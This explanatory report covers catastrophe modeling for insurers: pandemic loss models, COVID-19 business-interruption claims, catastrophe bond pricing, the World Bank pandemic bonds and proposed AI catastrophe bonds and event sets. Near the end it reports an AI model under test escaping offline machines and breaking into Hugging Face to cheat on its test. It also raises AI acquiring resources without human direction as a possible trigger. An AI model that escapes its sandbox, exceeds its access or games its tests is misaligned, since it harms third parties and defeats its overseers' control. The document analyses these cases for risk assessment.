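The uniform European charge has the opposite age pattern to COVID-19. It raises the risk of death by 150% for a 30-year-old with a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a year, but by only 1.5% for an 85-year-old with a 1-in-10 chance. Lledó, Pavía and Salas (2023) argued from Spanish data that neither this pattern nor the charge's one-year duration protects insurers adequately against a pandemic. CEIOPS's reason for ignoring the savings on annuities did not hold for COVID-19, since many of those who died were old enough to be drawing annuities.

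A pandemic can cause investment losses at the same time as insurance claims. Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2014) describe a stress test of US life insurers that did not explicitly model a fall in asset values, although its designers recognised that a severe pandemic could cause a recession.

### Closures without physical damage

Swiss Re had estimated its 1-in-200-year pandemic loss at $2.4 billion, according to the company's *Insurance Risk*. COVID-19 cost the company about $3.9 billion in 2020, but only about $1 billion of that was for life and health. Most of the rest came from cancelled events and interrupted businesses. AIR had warned users in 2016 that its model left out event cancellation, travel, liability and medical malpractice.

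In these models, public health measures could only reduce an insurer's loss, because they slowed the spread of infection. The same measures caused losses for insurers of concerts or restaurants. Excess deaths in Australia, Japan and New Zealand were below zero for 2020 and 2021, yet all three countries closed their borders to most visitors and many businesses lost income. A model that calculated losses from deaths would have shown almost no losses in these countries.

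Modelers knew that behaviour mattered. Madhav and colleagues wrote in 2017 that fear, which keeps people away from workplaces and public places, was a primary cause of economic damage in pandemics. They cited World Bank simulations in which this avoidance cost more than sickness and death did. But the models' main customers sold life and health insurance and had little need for estimates of lost restaurant income.

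Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 restaurants that each earn $1,000 a day. A fire that closes one of them for 90 days costs $90,000. A hurricane would affect only the restaurants on one stretch of coast. A government order that closes them all for 90 days costs $180 million, regardless of how many people in the country are infected.

Whether the insurer owes the $180 million depends on the wording of its policies. Business interruption insurance normally pays for lost income only after physical damage to the property. Many US insurers also added virus exclusions after the 2003 SARS outbreak. Thousands of US businesses sued, arguing that losing the use of their premises was a physical loss, and most courts ruled against them.

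In Britain, many policies had extensions that covered closures by the authorities or cases of a notifiable disease nearby, often within 25 miles. Insurers argued that the extensions covered only the effects of the local outbreak, and that customers would have lost the money anyway because of cases elsewhere. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court mostly sided with the policyholders. It held that every case in the country had helped to cause the national restrictions, so a single case within the radius was enough. By late March 2020 most places in Britain had a case within 25 miles, so the radius did little to limit the insurers' total loss.

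If the restaurants' insurer had thought there was a 30% chance that a court would rule against it, its average loss would have been $54 million. But, as with the New Orleans levees, its actual loss would have been either nothing or the full amount. To calculate the full amount in advance, it would have needed to record each policy's wording alongside the property's address and value.

### Early estimates of the non-life loss

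Carrier Management reported that in 2020 Willis Towers Watson (now WTW) modeled a worst case of $80 billion in COVID-19 losses for key property-casualty lines. That May, Lloyd's estimated the non-life industry's claims at $107 billion. By early 2022, insurers and reinsurers had reported roughly $40 billion to $45 billion in losses.

The totals cover different lines and countries, so the comparison is rough. Willis Towers Watson's figure was a worst case, so an outcome below it neither confirms nor refutes it. The Lloyd's figure was a better test, and it was more than double the outcome. The US court rulings probably explain part of the gap, and better data on the virus would not have helped predict them.

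### The cover nobody bought

In May 2018 the broker Marsh launched PathogenRX, which covered business interruption from outbreaks without requiring physical damage. Munich Re underwrote it and Metabiota did the modeling, according to Insurance Journal's *New Marsh Coverage Protects Businesses From Pandemic Losses* (2018). One of the policy's triggers was Metabiota's Pathogen Sentiment Index. Marsh's chief executive told a House subcommittee that the company aimed the product at airlines, hotels, casinos, shops and builders (Doyle, 2020). No company had bought it when the pandemic came, according to Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020).

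In *Is Pandemic Insurance the Answer?* (Twin Cities Business), an executive at a Marsh subsidiary said buyers did not think the risk justified the premium. Fortune (2020) blamed both limited supply and limited demand, and noted that it is hard to sell protection against something that has not happened in a hundred years.

Pandemic cover was expensive because a single pandemic could trigger every policy at once, and better marketing could not have changed that. Suppose a hotel chain wants $100 million of cover against a pandemic with a 0.5% annual chance. The average claim is $500,000 a year. But an insurer with 50 such customers could owe $5 billion at once. If it set aside that much capital, and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, each customer would have to pay another $5 million a year. An insurer with plenty of other business could hold less capital, but the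 premium would still be several times the average claim. At the 2% to 3% rate that Madhav and colleagues now give, the average claim would be $2 million to $3 million a year, so a policy priced on the 0.5% rate would have been much better value than it looked.

Marsh proposed that the government act as reinsurer, much as it does for terrorism, so that nobody would have to set aside the $5 billion in advance. None of the pandemic insurance bills introduced in Congress during COVID-19 became law.

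### What modelers and insurers changed

Insurers responded mainly by adding explicit disease exclusions to property and event policies. Marsh's *Building Pandemic Resilience Through Public-Private Partnership* reported that some also tried to cut back disease cover in workers' compensation or refused to cover employers with a high risk of infection. Marsh was still offering PathogenRX in 2021, according to its *PathogenRX* (2021) fact sheet.

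Moody's RMS's *Building a New Frontier in Pandemic Risk Modeling Post-COVID-19* (2023) announced a rebuilt model. It uses data on how much different age groups mix, so a school closure now has a different effect from a full lockdown. It also includes the season in which a respiratory virus starts to spread and estimates illness as well as deaths. These changes should improve estimates of who falls ill and dies, but they alone don't show what a lockdown costs the insurer of a closed hotel. Verisk has added diseases spread by insects and ticks to its model, which covers deaths in the same seven countries as AIR's software did in 2018.

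Madhav and colleagues warn that their assumptions about behaviour may fail in the most extreme pandemics. Governments might impose mass quarantines that bring deaths below the modeled figure, or society might break down and push deaths far above it.

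## Catastrophe bonds: what prices say about tail risk and how triggers fail

An insurer that doesn't want to set aside its own money for a pandemic or a hurricane can raise it from investors with a catastrophe bond. The bond's market price depends on much more than how likely the disaster is, though people sometimes treat it as a measure of that likelihood. A bond may also fail to pay in a real disaster. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed almost 2,300 people.

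### Replacing reinsurance with a bond

Suppose the town's insurer sponsors a $60 million catastrophe bond to replace its reinsurance contract, which pays up to $60 million of its losses above $40 million. The insurer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this bond. The vehicle sells the bond to investors and keeps the proceeds as collateral, usually in safe assets that it can sell quickly. Each year the investors receive a coupon, which combines the interest on the collateral with a payment from the insurer. The insurer's payment, as a percentage of the bond's principal, is called the spread.

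If no covered disaster happens before the bond matures, usually after a few years, the investors get their $60 million back. If hurricane C strikes, the vehicle pays the insurer $44 million and the investors get back $16 million. The insurer doesn't have to worry about a reinsurer going bankrupt after a bad storm, because the money is already in the vehicle.

Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026) puts the value of outstanding catastrophe bonds at just under $65 billion in mid-2026. US hurricanes are the most important peril.

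### Triggers and the losses they miss

The town's bond has an actual-loss trigger, so it pays according to the insurer's own claims. The payout matches the loss closely but can be slow, because claims may take years to settle. Investors also bear the cost of the insurer's poor exposure data and careless claims handling.

To avoid these problems, the insurer could use an industry index, which makes the bond pay when the whole industry's loss passes a set amount. Or it could use a parametric trigger, which is based on a physical measurement such as air pressure or earthquake magnitude. Both can leave a gap between the payout and the insurer's own loss, known as basis risk.

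Suppose two bonds each pay the full $60 million when triggered. The index bond pays if a hurricane costs the industry more than $20 billion, and the parametric bond pays if a storm's central pressure is below 940 hectopascals when it passes the town. Hurricane C costs the industry $12 billion and has a pressure of 945 hectopascals. Hurricane D costs $25 billion and has a pressure of 925. Another storm misses the town but costs the industry $50 billion elsewhere.

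| Trigger | Hurricane C (insurer loses $84m) | Hurricane D (insurer loses $144m) | Storm elsewhere (no loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $44m | $60m | 0 |
| Industry index | 0 | $60m | $60m |
| Physical measurement | 0 | $60m | 0 |

With either alternative, the insurer would bear the full $84 million from hurricane C instead of $40 million. Raising the pressure threshold to 950 would make the parametric bond pay for C, but also for storms of similar pressure whose strongest winds missed the houses.

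Parametric triggers allow quick payouts. After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, a Caribbean facility that sells parametric cover to governments promised to pay Jamaica $70.8 million within 14 days, subject to a final check of the model, according to Carrier Management (2025). Artemis' *Peru government confirms $60m cat bond payout on the way* describes a bond that paid after a magnitude 8.0 earthquake. Seismologists can measure an earthquake's magnitude within hours, and neither Peru nor the investors could influence the result.

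### Why a spread is not a probability

Investors need a spread that covers their expected loss, the share of the principal they lose in an average year, and they want a premium for taking the risk:

spread = expected loss + risk premium.

If a bond has a 6% spread and a modeled expected loss of 2%, the premium is 4 percentage points. This is usually expressed as a multiple, the spread divided by the expected loss, which here is 3. Someone who read the 6% as the annual chance of losing the principal would overestimate that chance threefold.

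The town's bond pays the insurer an average of $0.47 million a year, so its expected loss is 0.8% of the principal. If investors ask for a 4% spread, the multiple (the spread divided by the expected loss) is about 5. In vendor Y's model, hurricane D is three times as frequent, which raises the expected loss to 1.2% and lowers the multiple to 3.4. The multiple therefore depends on which model the buyer believes, even though the spread is observed in the market.

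Multiples also vary between bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) cites historical multiples of about 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly modeled risks. Investors who already hold many Florida hurricane bonds have reason to accept a lower multiple on a bond that covers disasters elsewhere, because a single storm is less likely to cause losses on all their bonds.

Spreads also change when the hazard has not. They rose after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, although part of that rise probably reflected the vendors' higher loss estimates. They rose again after Hurricane Ian in 2022 and were unusually high in early 2023. Investors' losses from Ian made them less willing to take more risk, although one storm was little evidence that hurricanes had become more frequent.

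The market has since softened. Moneycab, reporting on a study by the reinsurer SCOR, says that spreads narrowed in 2026 during an exceptionally quiet season. Risk-adjusted US reinsurance prices had already fallen by 15 to 20% at the June and July renewals, so buyers paid less for the same modeled losses.

One quiet season is very weak evidence that the risk has fallen. But if the spread then fell from 6% to 5%, someone who always divided it by 3 would conclude that the expected loss had dropped from 2% to 1.7%.

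A spread can still put an upper bound on the loss investors expect, because they seldom knowingly accept less than they expect to lose. A 6% spread implies that they expect to lose no more than about 6% a year. If the spread is 2 to 5 times the expected loss, the expected loss is between 1.2% and 3%. These figures describe what investors believe, and much of their information comes from the same vendor models, so the spread is not an independent check on those models.

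Spreads can also rank risks, as long as the bonds cover similar perils, have similar triggers and sell at about the same time. Otherwise a bond with a higher expected loss can have a lower spread. A Florida bond with a 2% expected loss and a multiple of 3 pays a 6% spread, while a European windstorm bond with a 2.5% expected loss and a multiple of 2 pays only 5%.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

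After the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries quickly. In June 2017 it sold $320 million of three-year bonds and arranged $105 million of swaps, contracts that paid out under the same conditions. Donor governments paid the premiums. AIR was the only modeler and later decided whether outbreaks met the conditions.

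The table combines the terms in the announcement by the World Bank (2017) with the modeled figures in Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Bonds | $225m | $95m |
| Swaps | $50m | $55m |
| Coupon above LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate | 6.50% | 11.10% |
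| Spread, according to Artemis | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Modeled annual chance of any loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modeled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Artemis' *World Bank adds $105m of pandemic swaps* (2017) gives both a coupon and a higher spread for Class A, and the multiples here use the higher figures.

These were the first bonds to cover pandemics in poor countries, and their multiples were still below 2. Investors offered to buy far more than was for sale. During marketing, spreads fell about 9% from the middle of the original price range, and Artemis reported no change in the modeled expected loss. The insurance broker Guy Carpenter, which helped sell the bonds, promoted their risk as unrelated to investors' other holdings.

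The two classes also show why one multiple doesn't work for every bond. The premium was 3.3 percentage points for Class A and 3.8 for the riskier Class B, so Class B had the lower multiple. Applying Class A's multiple to Class B's spread would give an expected loss of 6.0% instead of 7.7%.

### No bond payout for Ebola, a late one for COVID-19

For a coronavirus outbreak, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists conditions that all had to hold:

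- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- The running total of cases had reached 250.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Laboratory-confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases, which included suspected ones.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, according to AIR's calculation.

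Class A investors could lose principal only if the death toll passed 2,500, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, and they could lose at most 16.67% of it to a coronavirus.

Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. Class B covered it, with payouts that rose with the number of deaths. Deaths reached 250, the threshold for the first payout of $45 million, in December. By June 2019 nearly 1,400 people had died, enough for investors to lose 60% of the principal, for a payout of about $90 million including the swaps. But the contract also required 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had only a few. The outbreak eventually killed almost 2,300 people, and neither the bonds nor the swaps paid anything.

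Olga Jonas, an economist who had coordinated the World Bank's work on pandemic influenza, criticised the cross-border condition in a *Nature* article quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Even Larry Summers Denounces World Bank's "PEF" Ebola Bonds That Enriched Investors* (2019). She pointed out that the World Health Organization listed more than 30 Ebola outbreaks confined to a single country and only one that had spread to several. Congo is also larger and more populous than the three West African countries hit in 2014 combined. The condition therefore excluded most Ebola outbreaks, although it fitted the disaster that had inspired the bonds.

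The COVID-19 outbreak officially began for the bonds on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March 2020. AIR first calculated that no payout was due because cases were not growing fast enough. Artemis thought falling cases in China, which counted as a borrowing country, might be the reason. AIR's second calculation was dated 16 April, more than five weeks after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. This time, AIR found that the growth condition had first been met on 31 March.

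The payout was $195.84 million. Investors lost all of Class B, which was $150 million including the swaps, and 16.67% of Class A, or $45.84 million. On 27 April the facility divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, and had transferred all of it by the end of September.

Such delays are costly because outbreaks grow. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites World Health Organization estimates that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. This nearly hundredfold rise took about as long as the minimum wait for a payout.

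### Jonas's criticism and the Bank's defence

Jonas argued that the Bank had to make a payout unlikely to attract investors. In Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020), she added that the Bank already had billions of dollars in emergency funds and did not need to pay investors for access to more. She also thought the publicity had encouraged complacency, when the main need was better disease surveillance.

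The Bank replied that the bonds covered only part of the problem. Michael Bennett, who ran its derivatives business, told Reuters that they were meant for cross-border events, according to Strohecker. A separate cash window paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo. In Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*, Mukesh Chawla, the facility's coordinator, said the facility was working as designed and that its premiums were low for catastrophe bonds. After the COVID-19 payout, the Bank noted that the world's poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, 0.62% of the global total. This fairly answers the charge that the money came late for those countries, although reported cases are a poor measure of infections where testing is limited.

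Chawla was right about the price. The modeled average payout, including the swaps, was about $21 million a year, or $64 million over three years. The donors paid about 1.7 times that, $107.2 million, in premiums. They received $195.84 million because a pandemic occurred. On AIR's figures, Class B had about a 26% chance of paying something within three years.

Jonas's point about the Bank's other funds is stronger. An insurer buys protection because one storm could bankrupt it, but the Bank did not face that risk. It planned to spend $160 billion on COVID-19 over 15 months. During the 2009 influenza outbreak, Mexico asked for $25.6 million from an existing Bank project and received it the next day. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, compared the bonds to "me insuring my toaster". For a lender that large, the useful part of the scheme would have been automatic early payment,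 which the triggers prevented.

On 2 March 2020, Artemis reported bids as low as 5 cents on the dollar for Class B, down from 45 to 55 cents a week earlier. This was a sensible price for a bond that would probably lose everything. The Class A bids were harder to explain. Some pricing sheets showed 75 to 80 cents, although Class A could lose only 16.67% to a coronavirus and so should have been worth about 83 cents even if a payout was certain. An influenza pandemic before July could have caused a larger loss, but that was very unlikely. The low Class A bids probably reflected sellers' need for cash or buyers' confusion about the terms.

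By then stock markets were falling too. Investors had bought the bonds partly because disasters usually have little effect on share prices, but the pandemic caused losses on both bonds and shares. The Bank didn't renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

### Bonds for AI catastrophes

Investors in existing catastrophe bonds may already be exposed to AI through cyberattacks. *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports the view in its title, which is held by the investment manager Man Group. Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. A bond that withstands the turbulence is good for investors, but an insurer relying on it for protection against AI-assisted attacks would want to know which attacks would trigger a payout.

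Daniel Reti, who runs a startup that quantifies AI risk, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies liability, propose catastrophe bonds for AI. A company developing advanced AI would sponsor a bond, which would pay for damage after a defined catastrophe. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and annual payments of 10 to 14% of the collateral. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral.

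The pool's size is therefore based on a guess about what developers would pay, not on an estimate of the damage. The US government's 2026 terrorism scenario produced $14.6 billion in insured losses, mostly from cyber claims. That is about 30 times the larger figure. If the developers shared one pool, one company's accident could also use up everyone's cover.

Reti and Weil assume a multiple of 4 to 6, but they apply it on top of the expected loss, which gives a spread of 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14%. The multiple is usually measured as the spread divided by the expected loss, which makes theirs 5 to 7. That is at or above the top of the historical range of 2 to 5, not broadly in line with it. At historical multiples, a bond with a 2% expected loss would pay a spread of 4 to 10%, and the same $50 million would support $500 million to $1.25 billion of bonds.

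The 2% is an assumption too, and the price of a real bond would do little to test it. A 12% spread would imply an expected loss of 1.7% at a multiple of 7, but 8% at the multiple of 1.5 that investors accepted for the riskier pandemic bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers assumed. But investors might also decline because they didn't understand the trigger or already owned too many technology shares.

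A price would also leave out the worst outcomes. Investors can lose no more than their principal, so they would ask for the same spread whether the catastrophe did $5 billion or $5 trillion of damage. They would ask for nothing extra to cover the chance of human extinction, because no one would be alive to collect it.

#### What would make the bonds pay

Reti and Weil discuss court awards, measurable events and industry-wide losses as triggers. They acknowledge that court awards would be accurate but slow. The collateral might have to stay in the vehicle for years after the bond was due to mature, and the bond would pay nothing for a catastrophe if no court held the developer liable.

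One proposed trigger is an AI gaining access to resources above a threshold without human direction. A payout could follow quickly, but the developer, who would receive the money, would often hold the logs that show whether the event happened. No independent body would measure it as seismologists measure an earthquake. Basis risk could also be very large. A faulty update to a widely used model could cost thousands of businesses their income without triggering a payout, because the AI had not acquired any resources, while an AI that passed the threshold might trigger one despite being shut down before it did any harm. Even for epidemics, which governments have counted for decades, *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* found no established standards for designing triggers.

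An industry-wide trigger would avoid arguments about which developer was at fault, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. Reti and Weil also concede that it would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

They think the most practical design might combine two triggers. A measured technical failure would move the money into escrow, and the vehicle would pay it out after a court confirmed liability. This would protect the collateral, but victims would wait as long as they would with a court trigger alone. The bond would also pay less often, because both conditions would have to be met. If the measurement caught 80% of real catastrophes and courts confirmed liability in 70% of those, the bond would pay in only 56% of catastrophes. The Ebola bonds failed because they also required more than one condition. Deaths in Congo far exceeded one threshold, but deaths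 in Uganda fell short of another.

#### A safety index that sets the price

Each developer's payment would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Reti and Weil expect the index to draw on the work of organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities.

The incentive would be small at first. At 12%, a $10 million payment buys about $83 million of cover. If a developer halved its expected loss from 2% to 1% and the multiple stayed at 6, it would save $5 million a year. Reti and Weil say these companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. If the market grew to $5 billion, as they think it could, and each of the five had $1 billion of cover, each would save $60 million a year, which might influence decisions.

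Someone would also have to decide how many index points equal a 1% change in expected loss. Credit-rating agencies can check their ratings against thousands of defaults, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Developers would learn which tests affected their score and could improve on those without becoming safer overall. If they could choose who scored them, they would have reason to prefer the lowest estimate, as insurers do when choosing a catastrophe model.

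#### Losing money on the bonds and on technology shares

Reti and Weil recognise that an AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to fall, and suggest that investors could collect the bonds' coupons while betting against those shares. An investor who holds $10 million of the bonds and expects a catastrophe to wipe them out and cut share prices by 30% would have to bet against $33 million of shares to cover the loss. In a year without a catastrophe, he would earn $1.2 million from a 12% spread, but if technology shares rose by 10% he would lose $3.3 million on the bet.

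Options that pay only if shares fall sharply would limit that loss, but they cost money every year. An investor who already owned technology shares could sell some of them or ask for a higher spread on the bonds. The extra spread would reflect his other holdings, so anyone who treated it as evidence about AI would overestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

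## An AI catastrophe model: listing the events and estimating their frequency

Reti and Weil assumed that an AI catastrophe bond would lose 2% of its principal in an average year. To calculate such a figure, a modeler would need an event set, which is a list of possible AI catastrophes with an annual rate for each. Insurers have started listing the events, but they have very little to base the rates on.

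### What counts as one event

AI failures can be harder to count than hurricanes because they may have no name, track or date. Suppose a flaw in a widely used model leads 1,000 companies to give customers wrong advice over eight months, and each company's claim costs their insurer $60,000, for a total of $60 million. If the flaw counts as one event, a reinsurance contract like the town's would pay the $20 million above $40 million, but if each company's mistake counts as a separate event, it would pay nothing. For a catastrophe model, a workable definition of an event is one cause that brings claims from many policyholders, however long the claims take to arrive.

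The definition also needs a minimum size. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that insurers generally use "catastrophe" for rare events costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup.

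An AI catastrophe model could include at least four kinds of event. An AI model used by thousands of businesses could fail for all of them at once. Criminals could use AI to attack many targets at once. AI agents, which plan and act with little or no human oversight, could cause damage without being told to. And AI that controls vehicles or machinery could injure people and destroy property.

### CyberCube's six families

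CyberCube, which sells models of cyber risk to insurers, published a more detailed classification in September 2026. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts AI losses into six event families.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Media, regulatory and protected information | The way developers build or train a model creates legal liability | Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, and it settled for $1.5 billion |
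| 2. Output generation failure | A person acts on bad output | Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with invented citations |
| 3. Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a bad decision | An OpenAI model under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 4. AI physical perils | A bad decision causes physical harm | A jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash |
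| 5. Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or manipulate it | Fraudsters stole $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup with a faked video call |
| 6. Supply chain and dependency failure | A model, or a service it needs, fails or disappears | The US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline after three days |

CyberCube's catalog describes a cyber event by its attacker, the attacker's methods, the shared technology involved and the resulting loss. Families 5 and 6 fit that description fairly well, but the first four mostly don't, because an AI system can cause losses while working as designed, with no attacker and no outage. For example, a cyber model would probably have no event for a hiring tool that turned down older applicants at hundreds of employers.

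The families classify causes rather than events. Most of the examples affected one company. Anthropic's settlement was large enough to count as a catastrophe, but one company paid it. The example closest to an accumulation is an attack in early 2026 in which someone with modest skills used AI to get into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries. The withdrawal of Fable 5 affected every user at once, but few businesses could have come to depend on it in three days.

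To turn family 6 into events, a modeler would have to specify which model fails, for how long and for how many businesses, then do the same for smaller and larger failures and give each one its own rate. Laux and colleagues give no rates for any of the families.

The boundaries between families also matter when adding up rates, because a modeler who estimated each family separately could count some cases twice. Laux and colleagues put the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a passenger a refund that did not exist, in family 3. It would fit family 2 just as well, since the chatbot gave bad information to a person who relied on it.

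Trout and colleagues describe two other causes of accumulation that don't fit well into the six families. A single court ruling could expand the liability of AI developers and raise losses for many unrelated policyholders. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. AI agents belonging to different companies could also react to one another and amplify a small error, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Researchers have produced such failures in experiments, but none has yet caused a catastrophic loss.

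### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into three classes: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. A claims record covers only the first. Their procedure, which they call dark speculation, aims to shrink the third class by adding to the second:

1. A team writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including the people and machines involved and what each does.
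2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the event's probability over a given period and its cost.
3. The underwriters also follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The team combines the estimates for imagined and observed events, and publishes the result with the story.
5. The team writes another story, and the process repeats.

The mathematics is close to that of a hurricane event set. Total losses up to time t are

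X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far, which follows a Poisson distribution with annual rate λ, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the losses have mean ξ and standard deviation σ, the average annual loss is λξ and its variance is λ(σ² + ξ²). Carpenter and colleagues' fuller version includes small, gradual losses, but the procedure deliberately ignores them.

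With O for observed events and I for imagined ones, the two estimates of the average annual loss are:

- with speculation: λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I
- from history alone: λ_O ξ_O + π λ_I ξ_I

Here π is the share of the imagined risk that an analyst accounts for without formal speculation. The second estimate is lower by (1 − π) λ_I ξ_I.

Suppose AI has caused one $200 million event every two years, an average loss of $100 million a year. Underwriters then add two hypothetical events, a long outage costing $4 billion once in 20 years and an attack costing $10 billion once in 100 years. These add $200 million and $100 million a year, for a total of $400 million. An analyst who relied on history and included the hypothetical events at only a fifth of those frequencies would estimate $160 million. The standard deviation of yearly losses would be about $1.35 billion in the underwriters' estimate and $0.62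 billion in the analyst's, so the analyst would also hold too little capital.

This result is largely built into the assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the speculators' estimate rather than the true average, and they assume that the analyst who does not speculate cannot have a better estimate of the imagined risk. If the underwriters had set both rates ten times too high, the true average would be $130 million, much closer to the $160 million estimate than to the $400 million one. The paper allows for errors in the loss estimates but assumes that they average out to zero. Underwriters who have all read the same few reports on AI could easily err in the same direction.

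Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to limit exaggeration. The writers produce alarming stories, and the underwriters can read them sceptically and assign a rate close to zero. The separation fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. The estimator averages the rounds within each category of risk, so an inflated estimate distorts the average most when there have been few rounds. If one estimate is $1 billion a year and the others are $50 million, the average is $525 million after two rounds and $145 million after ten.

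Carpenter and colleagues recommend detailed stories that include a point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. That point helps planners see where to add safeguards, and the detail makes losses easier to estimate. But every added detail makes the exact story less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing. Underwriters need a rate for all outages of a similar kind, not for one that starts at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. The US terrorism data call, the paper's main precedent, has insurers report losses but not probabilities, so it is little help in judging whether underwriters can estimate such rates.

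The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently at a constant rate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to power grids and transport could disrupt financial markets. They add that an AI system with harmful goals might choose actions that people had not imagined, which would be a reason to keep some scenarios secret.

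### Quiet years and incident counts

Insurers have gone roughly four years without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By the 3/n bound, this rules out only rates above 0.75 a year at 95% confidence. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 67% if the true rate is one in ten years and 96% if it is one in 100, so such a record is only about 1.4 times as likely under the lower rate.

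Even the bound of 0.75 may be too low for the coming year, because far fewer people and businesses used AI in 2023. Trout and colleagues report an index of AI use that grew about 350% a year, or 4.5-fold, from 2023 to 2025. If use kept growing at that pace and the chance of a catastrophe were proportional to it, the four years would count as only about 1.3 years at the latest level of use, and the bound would rise to about 2.3 a year. But the chance may not be proportional to use. As a large provider gains customers, its systems might fail no more often, but each failure would cost more.

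Counts of AI incidents provide more data but measure something different. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's yearly count rose from 179 in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's report on a study by the insurer Allianz Commercial. That is growth of about 59% a year. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2% in four databases of incidents and lawsuits, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He warned that these figures reflect reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in database coverage, as well as risk. The twofold difference between databases suggests these effects are large.

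The number of incidents can also grow while the rate per use falls. In Trout and colleagues' data, incidents doubled and use grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more costly, because disputes over refunds have given way to lawsuits over deaths.

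To estimate the frequency of catastrophes from a count of incidents, a modeler needs the share of incidents that become catastrophes. The 2025 count implies about one catastrophe every 2.2 years if that share is one in 1,000, and about one every 220 years if it is one in 100,000. The 939 incidents in MIT's data from 2023 to 2025 included no insured catastrophe, which rules out only shares above about one in 313 at 95% confidence.

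Claims data don't settle the matter yet either. Allianz says AI would not rank among its top 20 causes of commercial losses, but also that AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify and that some losses appear under cyber, product liability or crime insurance. The true number of AI claims is therefore probably higher than the recorded number, though Allianz's figures don't show by how much.

### Replaying near misses

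Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so there are more of them to count. According to Carrier Management, Lloyd's and RMS have suggested that insurers study how past catastrophes and near misses could have turned out differently. This method resembles Hakim and Agrawal's work, which turned Hurricane Fiona into a storm much like Sandy.

An insurer could apply it to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data for other organisations. In Laux and colleagues' account, a new OpenAI model was working on a test problem on computers that were supposed to be offline. It found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help it cheat on the test. They add that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents.

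The insurer would keep the main facts and change one detail at a time. In one scenario, the intruder takes customers' confidential data. In another, it damages files that thousands of companies use in their own products. In a third, nobody notices the breach for two months. The insurer can estimate the cost of each scenario. The second would affect companies that had never dealt with OpenAI.

The rate of a catastrophe is then

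rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

If such breaches happen twice a year and one in 50 would become a catastrophe, the rate is 0.04 catastrophes a year, or one in 25 years. If one in 500 would, the rate is one in 250 years. Investigators can count the breaches if companies report them. Experts still have to judge what share would become catastrophes, but they can examine real incidents step by step, so this should be easier than guessing about AI catastrophes in general.

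The share will be too high if the insurer replays a breach with only worse outcomes and leaves out those where it failed early or did no harm. The same breach is also less likely to recur if developers have fixed the weakness.

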